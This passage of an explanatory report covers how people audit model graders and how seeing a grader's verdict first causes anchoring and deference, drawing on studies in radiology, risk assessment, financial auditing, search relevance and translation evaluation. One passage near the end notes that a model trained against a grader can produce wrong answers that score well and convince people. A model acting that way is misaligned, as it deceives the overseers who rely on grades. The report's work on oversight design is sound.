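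In the rearrest study, 531 laypeople each judged 40 offender profiles, according to Berger and colleagues, who reused its data. One group saw the tool's estimate together with the profile, while the other answered first and could then revise. Fogliato and colleagues found no sign of anchoring in the first group, and the two groups performed almost equally well. Surprisingly, the revised probabilities of those who had answered first were closer to the tool's estimates than the first group's were. Seeing the estimate separately may have drawn more attention to it, or participants may have taken the second question as a hint to change their answers.

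*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), a later reanalysis, compares participants with an ideal decision-maker who uses the available information perfectly. The scores this decision-maker could achieve differed between the two conditions, so the participants' similar scores don't necessarily mean that the order made no difference. The rearrest study also cites an earlier experiment by Green and Chen, in which people who recorded an answer first made more accurate predictions.

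### Resistance to good advice

The main objection to sequential review is that people who have committed to an answer reject good advice as well as bad. The veterinary study offers the clearest evidence. Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars to examine 40 X-rays of dogs and decide which of 33 findings were present in each. Eleven saw an AI's results alongside the X-ray. The other eight recorded provisional diagnoses, which they could revise after seeing the AI's results. The reference answers were the majority opinions of 10 to 13 other radiologists.

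The eight radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, equal to about 5% of the cases in which they had disagreed with the AI. This reluctance was often a mistake. Their final diagnoses were right 90% of the time, compared with 94% for the AI. They disagreed with the AI on 11% of findings, and because each answer was yes or no, exactly one side was right each time. The 4-point gap in accuracy means that the AI was right and the radiologists wrong on about 7.5% of all findings, while the reverse was true on about 3.5%. The AI was therefore right in roughly two-thirds of the disagreements.

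For the findings with the most reliable reference answers, Fogliato and colleagues also separated the cases by whether the AI was right.

| | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the AI's results immediately | 96% | 62% |
| Answered first | 94% | 66% |

Participants who answered first were slightly less accurate when the AI was right and slightly more accurate when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 90%, compared with 91% for the others, a difference too small for this study to confirm.

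Because the second group revised so little, their final answers are nearly blind labels and can be used to roughly estimate deference in the first group. Those who answered first disagreed with the AI 11% of the time, compared with 9% for those who saw its results immediately, so seeing the results immediately removed about a fifth of the disagreements. That is well below the 50% in the worked example. Most of the effect came from findings that did not need urgent treatment. When the AI flagged one of these, 76% of the diagnoses in the immediate group agreed with it, compared with 65% among those who answered first. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%.

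Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished diagnosis takes effort, and they cite research on people's reluctance to reverse decisions. One study they mention found that people regretted reversals more, even when the outcomes improved. The design may also have contributed, since each X-ray had 33 findings and the form didn't ask the radiologists to respond to each disagreement. In an audit with one verdict per item, requiring auditors to either keep or revise their first judgment would at least make them notice the disagreement.

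Both groups wanted a colleague's opinion on about 1% of findings overall. But when radiologists disagreed with the AI by reporting a finding it had not flagged, those who answered first wanted a second opinion 6% of the time, compared with 11% in the other group. The organiser of an audit should therefore decide which disagreements go to a second person, rather than rely on auditors to ask for help.

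People may be less reluctant to change their first answer when they have put less effort into it. Crowdworkers in the rearrest study spent a median of 10 seconds per case, while the veterinary radiologists spent about three minutes on each X-ray and were working within their own profession. This difference is consistent with the studies' different results, but the studies also differed in many other ways.

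An audit could also reveal evidence before the verdict. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) asked people to classify house prices as low, medium or high. Some saw a model's prediction and the evidence for it. Others saw evidence for and against all three answers but no prediction. The second group made more accurate decisions and relied less on the model's mistakes, but they also rejected its correct answers slightly more often. After an auditor's first label is locked, an audit could show the best reasons for passing and failing the item, and then the verdict. The grader would have to produce reasons for both outcomes, and the reasons for the wrong one might persuade an auditor to abandon a correct label.

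### Helpful and harmful revisions

A high rate of revision does not necessarily mean that auditors are using the grader well. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) tested 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers on X-rays of the hand and arm. Participants first judged without help whether each image was abnormal. They then saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI, and finally its diagnosis with a confidence percentage. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

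After seeing the diagnosis, students said they changed their minds 33% of the time, compared with 19% for qualified radiographers. The table gives the change in each group's accuracy, in percentage points, from the first judgment to the last.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Students | +13.0 | −9.6 |
| Qualified radiographers | +14.7 | −4.3 |

The students changed their minds more often, but they gained no more from correct advice and lost more than twice as much from wrong advice. They were not selective enough about which advice they followed, so encouraging them to be more open to the AI would probably not have helped.

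These figures are net changes, so a gain of 13 points could come from 13 helpful revisions per 100 decisions and no harmful ones, or from 20 helpful and 7 harmful. Some of the change may have come from looking at the same X-rays again. The groups were small, and 43% of participants took the test on a mobile phone, so the exact percentages may not carry over to clinical work.

Showing an explanation before the verdict may lower accuracy. On the abnormal examinations, participants' accuracy fell from 66% to 58% after they saw the heat map, then rose to 72% after they saw the diagnosis. A grader's highlighted passages could similarly direct an auditor to the wrong part of an answer.

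An audit that stores both labels can separate helpful revisions from harmful ones on items with settled answers:

| First label | Second label | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Helpful revision |
| Right | Wrong | Harmful revision |
| Wrong | Wrong | Missed correction, if the grader was right |
| Right | Right | Correct resistance, if the grader was wrong |

In the worked example, the auditor makes 60 helpful and 12 harmful revisions, and misses 27 corrections that the grader's verdict could have prompted. If the items have no settled answers, someone else can judge a random sample of the disagreements without knowing which label came from the auditor and which from the grader. Without those judgments, the analyst could only count how often the auditor moved towards the grader and would not know whether she should have.

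### When resistance matters to an audit

An estimate of the grader's error rate uses only the auditor's first labels, so it is unaffected if she never revises them. If the audit's only purpose is to estimate that rate, the organiser can skip the reveal and save time.

Resistance matters more when the organisation wants a list of individual grader errors. The 204 disagreements in the worked example include 117 real errors, so 43% are false alarms. After the auditor's revisions, 132 disagreements remain, of which 105 are real errors and 20% are false alarms. Engineers would waste less time on the shorter list, but they would miss the 12 errors where she wrongly accepted the grader's verdict. They could check the 132 first and then the 72 she withdrew.

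The harm is greatest when the second label becomes the final answer. An auditor who never revises leaves all 87 of her correctable mistakes in the answer key, while one who revises indiscriminately may add even more mistakes. An organisation can reduce both risks by having another person settle disagreements, as Agudo and colleagues recommend when a person and an AI disagree.

### Careless first answers

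An auditor who knows that the verdict will follow may enter a quick guess and think about the item only if the grader disagrees. Her first label is then still blind, but less accurate than usual. If carelessness lowers her accuracy from 90% to 80%, she will disagree with 278 of the 1,000 verdicts. An analyst who still assumes 90% will estimate that the grader is wrong on 22% of items instead of the true 13%. Deference has the opposite effect, making the analyst underestimate the grader's error rate.

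The organiser can also mix items with settled answers into the queue and calculate the auditor's accuracy from her first labels on them. An earlier blind test may overstate her accuracy during sequential review, because she wasn't expecting any help when she took it. The settled items must look like the others, or she may be careful only with those.

Time records can also help identify auditors who put little effort into their first judgments, but the software should measure the time spent on each item before the reveal. Total time isn't a reliable measure of effort. Many participants in the rearrest study spent only seconds on most cases but took a long time to finish the survey because they took breaks. Fogliato and colleagues point out that accuracy on a difficult task isn't a good measure of effort either, because careful people can also do badly.

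Delaying the reveal until the end of a batch reduces the temptation to enter a guess, because the auditor can no longer correct it moments later. To revise it, she has to return to an item she has partly forgotten. But this also makes honest revisions harder, which could worsen the reluctance seen among the veterinary radiologists. A batch of 20 or 30 items may be a reasonable compromise when the organisation needs both labels.

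### Influence from earlier reveals

An auditor also learns from each reveal. Suppose she first passes a solution to the equation problem, and the grader fails it because of the extra answer, x = 1. On the next equation, she will probably substitute the answers into the equation before giving her first label. That makes her a better auditor, but it also makes her labels more like the grader's. If the grader wrongly fails every answer that lacks a unit, she may start to do the same.

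When she records later first labels, she therefore doesn't know the grader's verdict on the current item, but she does know something about its general tendencies. If this knowledge removes even 10% of the disagreements she would otherwise have reported, the formula gives a grader error rate of 10.5% instead of 13%.

Seeing a grader's earlier verdicts can also change how much auditors trust it. In the radiography study, average trust in the AI fell by 0.7 points on a 0-to-5 scale among both students and qualified radiographers, although the researchers never told them the right answers. In the veterinary study, the group that saw the AI's results immediately found them useful more often than the group that answered first. The gap grew from less than 10 percentage points for the first five X-rays to about 30 points for the last five. People evidently form opinions of a system as they use it,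 which may affect how they respond to later verdicts.

If the queue is shuffled, the analyst can check whether the auditor's first labels disagree with the grader's verdicts less often as the audit goes on. A decline could mean that the auditor is copying the grader's tendencies or that she is making fewer mistakes of her own. Her accuracy on items whose correct label is settled helps to distinguish the two, as long as the grader got some of those items wrong.

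Keeping all verdicts hidden until the auditor has labelled the whole sample prevents this influence entirely. If that would delay the work too much, the analyst can estimate the error rate from a random first batch, labelled before any verdicts are revealed, and use later batches only for final decisions. Auditors who need practice beforehand can practice on items with known answers. Similarly, participants in the rearrest study learned the actual outcomes for the first 14 offenders before they saw the tool's predictions for the rest.

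## How financial auditors keep an independent view of a number

A company may report that its customers owe it $50 million, and an auditor has to decide whether that figure is about right. (In this section, "auditor" means a financial auditor unless a grader is mentioned.) She usually sees the figure before she starts work, as in a verdict-first review. If the figure influences her own estimate, the estimate is not an independent check.

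To keep an independent view of a figure, accountants sometimes hide it from the person who checks it. More often they let her see it but expect her to work out her own figure, or they rely on the objectivity of a reviewer who sees everything.

### Counting without the recorded quantity

Hiding the figure is easiest when someone can count the thing itself. For a March 2002 guide to inventory counts, GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, studied 12 sites at seven companies it considered leaders in the field. At 10 of the sites, counters worked blind, meaning they received each item's part number, description and location but not the quantity on record. The counters were the companies' own staff, not outside auditors, but they faced the same temptation to accept an existing number.

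GAO's main concern was that a counter who knows the recorded quantity may not count at all. She may glance at the shelf, decide it looks about right and copy the number down. The record can also change what she thinks she should count. If it shows a quantity of 1 and she finds a box of 20 items, she may write 1 because she assumes the recorded unit is a box.

Blind counts also guard against dishonesty. At seven sites, the counters included warehouse staff who looked after the goods and might have wanted to conceal a loss, and all seven sites counted blind. The other five used counters with no other warehouse duties, and three of these also counted blind. Managers at the remaining two sites said counters who knew the recorded quantity could often resolve a discrepancy while still at the shelf. To offset the risk, they kept a history of who had counted what, and supervisors reviewed the counts.

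Some of the companies held counters responsible for counting accurately, but not for matching the records. The same rule would make sense in an audit of a model grader, because an auditor whose manager questions only her disagreements with the grader will soon learn to agree with it.

A matching count is stronger evidence that someone did the check than a matching pass-or-fail label. If the records show 437 bolts and a blind counter also writes 437, she has almost certainly counted them. In the worked example, an auditor who marked every solution correct without reading any would still agree with the grader on 690 of the 1,000 items. Asking the auditor to identify the line where a solution goes wrong would make it harder to agree by luck.

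### Asking customers to fill in the balance

An auditor can check what customers owe a company by sending them letters, known as confirmation requests, that ask for the amount. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the rules for audits of American public companies, regulates these letters. Its current rules, in *AS 2310* (2023), apply to financial years ending on or after June 15, 2025.

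One kind of confirmation request states the balance in the client's books and asks whether the customer agrees. A blank form asks the customer to fill in the balance. The PCAOB notes that blank forms may provide more reliable evidence, but that fewer customers may reply because they take more effort. When customers don't reply, the auditor has to check their balances in other ways, such as by looking at later payments or shipping documents.

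The standard gives no figures for either effect, but an invented example shows how the choice depends on their sizes. Suppose an auditor writes to 100 customers, and the client has recorded the wrong balance for 10 of them. If she prints the recorded balances on the forms, 80 customers reply, including eight of the 10, but half of those eight sign without checking, so she learns of four errors. If she leaves the balances blank, only 60 customers reply, including six of the 10, but they all look up what they owe, so she learns of six errors.

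Auditors find more errors with the blank form here because they lose only a quarter of the replies, whereas they miss half of the errors when the balance is printed. If only 10% of customers signed without checking, auditors would find more errors with the printed form, about seven.

An auditor can see when a reply is missing, and the PCAOB requires her to follow it up and, if she still hears nothing, to check the balance another way. But she cannot tell a careless signature from a careful one. This favours the blank form even when the two forms find equally many errors. The case for it is stronger in a grader audit, because an organisation that pays its auditors can insist on an answer for every item.

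A negative confirmation request asks the customer to reply only if the stated balance is wrong. Silence may mean that the balance is right or that nobody opened the letter, so the PCAOB does not accept these requests as sufficient evidence on their own. A review screen has the same weakness if it lets a grader's verdict stand unless the auditor flags it.

The PCAOB also requires the auditor to choose the balances herself and to deal directly with the customers, so that nobody can intercept or alter the replies. For the same reason, the team that built a grader should not choose the audit sample or collect the labels.

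### An expectation of one's own

Some figures depend on the future, so nobody can count or confirm them. A company that is owed $50 million has to estimate how much it will never collect. Suppose it lost an average of 2% over the past five years and therefore expects to lose $1 million. The PCAOB's standard on accounting estimates, *AS 2501*, allows the auditor to test the process that produced this figure, develop an independent expectation, look at what happened afterwards, or combine these approaches.

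To test the process, she examines the company's records of past losses, its use of a five-year average and its arithmetic. If she finds nothing wrong, she also arrives at $1 million. But if several large customers are in an industry that has just collapsed, a five-year average will barely reflect that, and an auditor who accepts the method will repeat the company's mistake however carefully she checks the rest. The PCAOB requires her to consider whether important assumptions fit current economic conditions, so a thorough test could still expose the flaw.

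To develop an independent expectation, she might instead look at the recent payments and finances of each of the largest customers and arrive at $3 million. The $2 million gap gives her a reason to find out why the two figures differ, though it does not prove that the company is wrong.

In the equation problem, checking each line of algebra tests the process, and solving the problem from scratch gives the auditor an independent expectation. But the second attempt isn't independent if it uses the same flawed method, so an auditor who also squares both sides and stops there will get the same wrong answer.

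Under AS 2501, an auditor's expectation counts as independent if she uses "some or all" of her own methods, data and assumptions. She can take the rest from the company, as long as she tests its data and evaluates its assumptions and methods. She must also take the company's process into account so that she doesn't overlook anything relevant. She may therefore know the company's figure and much of the reasoning behind it before she forms her own expectation.

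PCAOB staff warned in *Audit Focus*, a May 2025 guide to auditing estimates, that cognitive bias could lead auditors to anchor on management's figure and give too much weight to evidence that confirms it. The guide expresses the staff's views and is not a rule.

Later events can provide evidence that doesn't depend on the company's reasoning. If the doubtful customers pay their bills in the next two months, the auditor can compare the estimate with the money received. She has to allow for changes in circumstances since the date of the accounts, which become more likely as time passes. Someone auditing a grader of computer code could similarly check whether the patches it accepted later caused failures.

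### The rule against circular auditing

Auditors also use some figures to estimate what others should be. A lender's interest income, for example, should roughly equal its average loans multiplied by its average interest rate. In a substantive analytical procedure under the PCAOB's *AS 2305*, the auditor builds an expectation from relationships like this one, compares it with the recorded amount and evaluates any significant unexpected difference.

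The PCAOB tells auditors to consider, while planning a procedure, how large a difference they can accept without further investigation. Doing this early makes it harder to excuse a larger difference later. But the standard has no rule on whether auditors should form their expectation of an amount before or after they see the recorded one.

In June 2024, the PCAOB (2024) proposed a replacement that would forbid auditors to develop an expectation from the company's own amount or from information based on it. The PCAOB calls this circular auditing. In its comment letter, the Center for Audit Quality (CAQ, 2024), whose members are audit firms, asked for a clearer definition of "company's amount". It argued that auditors might take the term to mean any information the company had prepared, not just the amount under examination.

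A ban on circular auditing restricts the inputs to the auditor's calculation but does not hide the recorded amount from her. If she has seen that amount, she could still choose, from several reasonable growth rates, the one that brings her estimate closest to it.

The proposal had not replaced the existing standard by August 2026. Williams says in *Chair Williams’ Statement on Proposal To Replace Standard on Substantive Analytical Procedures* that the main parts of that standard largely resemble rules that took effect in 1989. Deloitte's *PCAOB Releases Update on Standard-Setting Priorities* (2026) lists no replacement among the plans for the rest of 2026. International standards may change too. CAQ (2026) reported in September that the board that writes them is consulting on new versions of its rules on audit evidence and analytical procedures.

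### Experiments on seeing the client's figure first

For more than 40 years, researchers have tested how a recorded amount affects auditors. In *Mitigating the Consequences of Anchoring in Auditor Judgments* (1982), Kinney and Uecker asked audit seniors (experienced staff below manager) to perform an analytical review of a client's figures and to infer from a sample whether the client's controls were working.

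In both cases, the results fitted the theory that people adjust too little from an anchor. Kinney and Uecker therefore suggested to auditors that it may be important to form expectations without considering the recorded values. They also presented a procedure that reduces anchoring when auditors draw conclusions from samples. A professional task force used their results to develop a standard on audit sampling.

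*How Does an Initial Expectation Bias Influence Auditors’ Application and Performance* (Pike, Curtis and Chui, 2013) cites four later experiments that found the same pull towards the recorded figure, whatever the trend in the client's accounts and however much information about earlier years the auditors had. Other research it cites found that instructions, accountability and experience did not overcome this pull.

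These experiments showed that auditors' expectations were biased, but not whether the bias led them to accept wrong accounts. Pike and colleagues followed auditors until they reached a conclusion. Their 59 participants were seniors at one of the four largest audit firms, with about four years' experience on average. They worked on a case, adapted from a real audit, in which a client reported a gross profit of $20.0 million when the correct figure was about $19.0 million. The client had calculated its profit from preset standard costs without properly adjusting them to what it actually spent.

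All participants received background information and three years of audited accounts. The researchers randomly chose 31 of them to see the current year's figures as well, including the reported gross profit. The other 28 saw these figures only after writing down an expectation. Everyone then learned that a manager wanted the change in gross profit investigated. They considered five possible explanations, two harmless and three involving an error, and read the results of an audit check on each.

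| | Saw the client's figure first | Formed an expectation first |
|---|---|---|
| Average expectation | $19.7 million | $18.1 million |
| Initial rating of the client's figure (1 = materially misstated, 10 = reasonably stated) | 6.5 | 4.3 |
| Ranked the check on the true cause as most relevant | 6 of 31 | 16 of 28 |
| Identified the true cause | 4 of 31 (13%) | 15 of 28 (54%) |
| Final rating of the client's figure | 6.2 | 5.1 |

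Seeing the client's figure moved the average expectation about 85% of the way from $18.1 million to the reported $20.0 million. But expectations formed without seeing it were no more accurate. They were about $0.9 million too low on average, while those formed after seeing it were about $0.7 million too high.

The blind group had an advantage because its errors did not follow the client's. Its expectations differed from the client's figure by $1.9 million on average, compared with $0.8 million in the other group, so its members had a larger difference to explain. Someone auditing a grader likewise needs her errors to be independent of the grader's, even if she is no more accurate than the grader.

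Seeing the figure early also affected how auditors read the evidence. Those who saw it early considered the harmless explanations more likely, and 65% eventually chose one of them. Even when they ranked the check on the true cause first, they identified that cause less often (two of six, compared with 14 of 16 in the blind group). Six people are too few for a precise comparison, but the pattern fits the selective accessibility model, in which an anchor brings to mind evidence that agrees with it.

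Both groups knew the client's figure by the time they investigated, which makes this experiment relevant to sequential review. Judging first still helped after the auditors had seen the figure. In Agudo and colleagues' criminal cases, however, participants who judged first were about as accurate as the others once both groups had seen the AI's wrong rating. One possible reason is that the financial auditors had new evidence to examine after seeing the figure and a large gap to explain, while Agudo and colleagues' participants had only the AI's rating to add to statements they had already read.

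The experiment probably understates the risk that auditors who see the client's figure first won't investigate. The manager's request made everyone investigate, whereas an auditor who found a small gap might normally have stopped there. In the earlier experiments, however, auditors with biased expectations requested extra information about as often as others. The experiment may overstate how much auditors rely on the client's figure, because the participants did not know the client and only about half had audited a manufacturer. Pike and colleagues add that time pressure could make the blind group behave more like the group that saw the figure, and that later reviews in a normal audit might catch the mistake.

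### When agreement makes a weak check look strong

An auditor who forms her expectation without seeing the client's figure can still misjudge how much her result proves. Glover, Prawitt and Wilks (2004), in *Why Do Auditors Over-Rely on Weak Analytical Procedures*, gave audit seniors a crude check on interest income that used highly aggregated data. The client's figure contained a material misstatement. The check produced a result close to that figure for some participants and a significantly different one for others.

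The check was equally crude in both conditions, but auditors rated its evidence as stronger when it agreed with the client. They then did a more detailed calculation that revealed the misstatement. Auditors whose first check had agreed with the client lowered their rating of it to about the level the other group had given from the start. They evidently knew enough to recognise the check's weakness, but had not applied that knowledge while the result was reassuring.

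Agreement also saves auditors work. When Glover and colleagues asked 68 other auditors whether an auditor would rather find a significant difference or none, 56 said none.

In a second experiment, auditors who had to describe the weaknesses of the crude check before calculating the result rated its evidence as weaker than other auditors did. The exercise made no difference among graduate auditing students, probably because they did not know enough about what makes such a check precise.

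The organiser of a grader audit could make a similar mistake. If auditors agree with the grader on 49 of 50 items, the organiser may decide that 50 items were enough, even though the same sample would have seemed too small if they had agreed on only 35. Recording the sample size and the audit's known weaknesses before anyone compares the labels would make this mistake harder to make.

### Estimates made after hearing management's preference

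One experiment seems to contradict the advice to judge first. In *Can Auditor-Developed Independent Estimates Reduce Management’s Biasing Influence*, Fitzgerald, Wolfe and colleagues (2020) compared auditors who developed an independent estimate before management tried to persuade them with auditors who developed one afterwards. Making the estimate afterwards reduced management's influence, but auditors who had made theirs beforehand remained susceptible.

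Fitzgerald and colleagues attribute this to recency, the tendency to give more weight to whatever one considered last. When an auditor makes her estimate after hearing from management, her own evidence is fresher in her mind than management's preference as she reaches a conclusion. The reverse is true if she hears from management last. In a supplementary experiment, auditors made no estimate, and the first information they received had more influence. The published version of the study, *When Does Developing an Independent Estimate Reduce the Biasing Influence*, concludes that auditors process information differently when they don't make an estimate.

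Recency and anchoring have opposite effects here, and a simple calculation shows when each would be stronger. In the earlier example, the company expects to lose $1 million on unpaid bills. Suppose the evidence alone would lead the auditor to $3 million, and her conclusion is a weighted average of the two figures, with 60% of the weight on whichever came last.

If she makes her estimate before hearing management's figure, she concludes 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = $1.8 million. If she hears management's figure first and still estimates $3 million, she concludes 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = $2.2 million, which is closer to the evidence. But hearing the figure first may also pull her estimate down. If her estimate falls below about $2.3 million, a third of the way to management's figure, she concludes less than $1.8 million and would have done better to estimate first. In Pike and colleagues' experiment, the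 pull was about 85%. Fitzgerald and colleagues' result suggests the pull was much weaker in their setting, perhaps because developing an estimate made the auditors work through the evidence.

The finding does not affect estimates of a grader's error rate, which use the auditor's first label, but it is a more serious challenge to second labels. Together with Agudo and colleagues' results, it suggests that recording a first judgment may do little to protect the auditor from being swayed by what she sees next. If recency is the reason, she should look at her own evidence again after seeing the grader's verdict. The software could then return her to the problem and ask her to repeat the decisive check before she chooses a final label.

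Pike and colleagues' participants followed roughly this sequence: they formed an expectation, saw the client's figure and then examined evidence. That may be why their early work still helped them at the end. But the two experiments differed in other ways, including the kind of influence participants faced. Management's attempt to persuade an auditor is closer to a grader's written argument than to a bare "pass", so the recency problem may be smaller when the grader gives no comment.

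### Review by someone who sees everything

Before an audit firm issues its report, an experienced person from outside the audit team reviews the work. Under the PCAOB's standard AS 1220, this engagement quality reviewer evaluates the team's most significant judgments and its conclusions. She talks to the team's leader and reads the relevant documents, so she knows the client's figures and the team's opinion of them from the beginning.

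The safeguards are rules about who can be the reviewer and what she can do. She must be independent of the client and competent to lead such an audit herself. A partner who led either of the client's two previous audits generally can't be the reviewer. She may not make the team's decisions for it, and the firm can't release its report until she approves.

A blind reviewer would have to repeat much of the audit, which would be far too expensive. Someone who reads the team's reasoning can also notice a missing step that a separate estimate would not reveal. But a reviewer can be objective and still know the team's answer, and the research that Pike and colleagues cite gives little reason to think that accountability or experience prevents anchoring.

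A senior engineer who reads a grader's verdicts and comments before a benchmark is released has a similar role. She may find a faulty rubric, and she has the authority to stop the release. But her approvals have the same weakness as any labels given after seeing the grader's verdict.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Financial auditors want to know whether the accounts are materially wrong. When they find a misstatement, they can ask the client to correct it, and they don't usually need to know how often the client makes mistakes. Knowing the client's figure is therefore less of a problem for them than knowing the grader's verdict is for someone estimating a grader's error rate.

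Hiding the answer is also much easier in a grader audit than in a financial one. Pike and colleagues consider it impractical to require financial auditors to form expectations before they see any of the current year's figures. The organiser of a grader audit can simply leave the verdict field out of the file. Accountants' frequent use of the client's figure is therefore a weak argument for showing auditors a grader's verdict.

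Managers may gain from a flattering figure, which gives them a reason to choose favourable assumptions and argue for them. The PCAOB warns in AS 2305 that managers who override controls can distort the relationships an auditor relies on, which makes analytical procedures alone poorly suited to detecting fraud. A model grader has no comparable stake in what the auditor concludes. Its mistakes may follow a pattern, but not one designed to escape her notice.

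Training a model against a grader can produce wrong answers that get high grades and also look convincing to people. Hiding the grader's verdict from auditors doesn't prevent this, because the answers themselves are persuasive.

In financial auditing, the PCAOB regards evidence from a knowledgeable outside source as generally more reliable than evidence that comes only from the company. Someone auditing a grader can likewise check an output against material the model did not write, such as a cited document, instead of relying on the model's explanation of why its answer is correct.

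## Showing the verdict first, and measuring how far auditors defer

An auditor who sees the grader's verdict first may work faster, because she can check a claim instead of searching for faults from scratch. If each item takes less time, the same budget pays for more items. The grader may also have flagged something she would overlook, such as the extra answer x = 1. The drawback is deference to the grader, which an organisation can measure by hiding some of the verdicts.

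### Time per item

Three studies timed people with and without an AI's output. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues timed radiologists reading mammograms. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, timed professional translators assessing translations. Schroeder and colleagues timed crowdworkers labelling themes in community conversations.

| Task | Without AI | With AI |
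|---|---|---|
| Reading a mammogram (two readers) | 21 seconds | 13 seconds |
| Assessing a translated segment | 58 seconds | 52 seconds |
| Labelling the themes in a quote, with GPT-4's suggestions | 54 seconds | 66 to 79 seconds |

The radiologists saved 38% of their time with the AI, but they also reached different decisions. They missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had missed. They also cleared 86% of healthy women, instead of 67%. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues cite an earlier study in which AI support increased reading time from 63 to 72 seconds, and can only speculate about why the results differ.

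The crowdworkers took longer when they were given suggestions, perhaps partly because they also had to rate them, but they felt more confident in their answers. Schroeder and colleagues had predicted that suggestions would speed people up.

Even a large time saving doesn't help an organisation estimate the grader's error rate. If verdict-first review cut the time per item by 38%, the organisation could audit about 1,600 items in the time it would otherwise take to audit 1,000. In the worked example, the larger sample would narrow the margin of error from about 2.3 percentage points to about 1.8, but the estimate would still be 0.3% when the true rate is 13%.

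The saving doesn't improve the final labels in the worked example either. Suppose the organisation needs labels for 1,615 items and can review either 1,000 of them blind or all of them verdict-first. Blind review gives about 1,435 correct labels if the grader's verdicts are kept for the other 615 items, compared with about 1,429 for verdict-first review. A less accurate auditor or a better grader could reverse this.

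### Filtering and display in the TREC relevance study

The 2024 TREC track that produced the citation-support study also tested ways of judging search results. Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, used a tool called UMBRELA, which asks GPT-4o to grade a passage's relevance to a query from 0 (unrelated) to 3 (devoted to the query and containing an answer). Assessors at NIST, the US standards agency that runs TREC, worked in three ways:

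- In the fully manual condition, they judged every passage without seeing UMBRELA's grades.
- In the filtered condition, they judged only passages that UMBRELA had graded 1 or higher, without seeing the grades.
- In the label-shown condition, they judged passages that had gone through the same filter, arranged in groups by grade, and knew each group's grade.

A fourth method used only UMBRELA's grades. The table shows how many passages people judged and how closely the resulting rankings of search systems matched UMBRELA's. Agreement is measured by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

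| | Fully manual | Filtered | Label shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | 27 | 29 | 30 |
| Passages per topic before filtering | 332 | 305 | 332 |
| Passages per topic that people judged | 332 | 188 | 195 |
| Agreement with UMBRELA, averaged over single topics | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Agreement with UMBRELA, all topics combined | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The filter reduced the number of passages by about 40% whether or not assessors saw the grades, so showing the grades did not contribute to this reduction. Showing the grades might have made each judgment faster, but Upadhyay and colleagues do not report how long judgments took.

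Agreement within topics was highest when assessors saw the grades, as anchoring would predict. But each condition used different topics, and the assessors chose which ones to judge. The effect also disappeared when Upadhyay and colleagues combined the topics. An organisation that checks only whether a grader ranks systems correctly could therefore miss substantial deference on individual items.

Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that the extra human work in the two assisted methods brought no obvious benefit for ranking systems. They treated the fully manual ranking as the standard, and UMBRELA alone came about as close to it as the assisted methods did. The study had no second assessor, so they could not tell how much of the remaining disagreement was ordinary variation between people.

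Filtering also means that nobody checks the discarded passages, a drawback these figures don't reflect. For a query about cancer rates on the "east coast", an assessor in the fully manual condition gave the top grade to a passage about people of Eastern European Jewish heritage. UMBRELA had graded it 0. Upadhyay and colleagues side with UMBRELA, but the filter would have hidden the disagreement. An audit that drops every item the grader failed would similarly miss any that it failed wrongly.

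NIST's *2024 RAG Search Track* (2025) publishes the individual judgments, each with a code for its condition and, where assessors saw UMBRELA's grade, that grade. The fairest comparison is between the filtered and label-shown conditions, which differ mainly in what the assessors saw, although their topics also differ.

### Pre-marked errors in translations

Zouhar and colleagues hired 21 professional translators to evaluate English-to-German translations. For each segment, the translators marked errors as minor or major and then gave a score from 0 to 100. In the assisted version, a tool based on GPT-4 had already marked possible errors but had not suggested a score. The translators could delete or move these marks and add their own. The tool marked errors liberally, because deleting a false mark takes less time than finding a missed error.

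Assistance cut the time per segment by only a tenth. Zouhar and colleagues emphasise the time per marked error, which fell from 71 to 31 seconds, but that figure exaggerates the saving in human work because the tool had already marked an average of 1.51 errors per segment before the translator began. The final average was 1.63 with assistance and 0.45 without it.

As in the TREC study, filtering saved more. The tool marked nothing in 24% of segments, and in nearly nine out of ten of these, the translators added nothing either. When Zouhar and colleagues gave all these segments a perfect score instead of using the translators' scores, only one pair of translation systems changed order.

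They checked for automation bias in several ways. The translators made about as many edits at the end of the task as at the beginning, which is evidence against growing complacency but doesn't rule out deference from the start.

Zouhar and colleagues also corrupted some translations and left the damage unmarked, at a rate of 12 for every 100 ordinary segments. Translators with assistance marked 71% of the planted errors, compared with 56% for those without it. However, the assisted translators scored the corrupted version below the original only 76% of the time, while the unassisted translators did so 86% of the time. The assisted translators were therefore still reading the text, although a planted error such as "the meeting squirrels are never" is much easier to notice than a subtle mistranslation.

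The marks lowered the average score from 81.8 to 76.7. Zouhar and colleagues suggest this may have happened because the marks drew attention to a translation's faults, and they regard the influence as mostly useful. With assistance, translators agreed more with each other and with their own scores from two months earlier. Shared marks could raise agreement even if they were wrong, so the closer match between assisted scores and a separate expert evaluation is better evidence of quality.

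Even so, Zouhar and colleagues advise against using this method to evaluate automatic metrics, because it favours the metric that supplied the marks. The tool, which is built on GPT-4, and the translators it assisted both ranked a GPT-4-based translation system first. The warning also applies to audits of model graders, since a model grader is an automatic metric.

### The rubber-stamp effect and retraining

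Dietz and colleagues compare the rubber-stamp effect to Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which people often gave an obviously wrong answer after hearing others give it. They also expect the effect to grow with fatigue and repetition, so that the evaluation's results increasingly match the model's even though human judges are still involved.

An organisation may train the next version of the grader on the auditors' corrections, which helps the errors they missed persist. In the worked example, the blind auditor mislabels 100 items, but only 13 of those errors match the grader's. The verdict-first auditor mislabels 115 items, and about 72 of those errors match the grader's.

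A new grader that learned the verdict-first labels perfectly would therefore keep 55% of the old one's errors, compared with 10% if it learned the blind labels. The old grader's errors could also be easy to learn because they may follow a pattern, such as accepting every answer that comes from correct algebra, whereas a blind auditor's slips may be scattered and therefore hard to learn.
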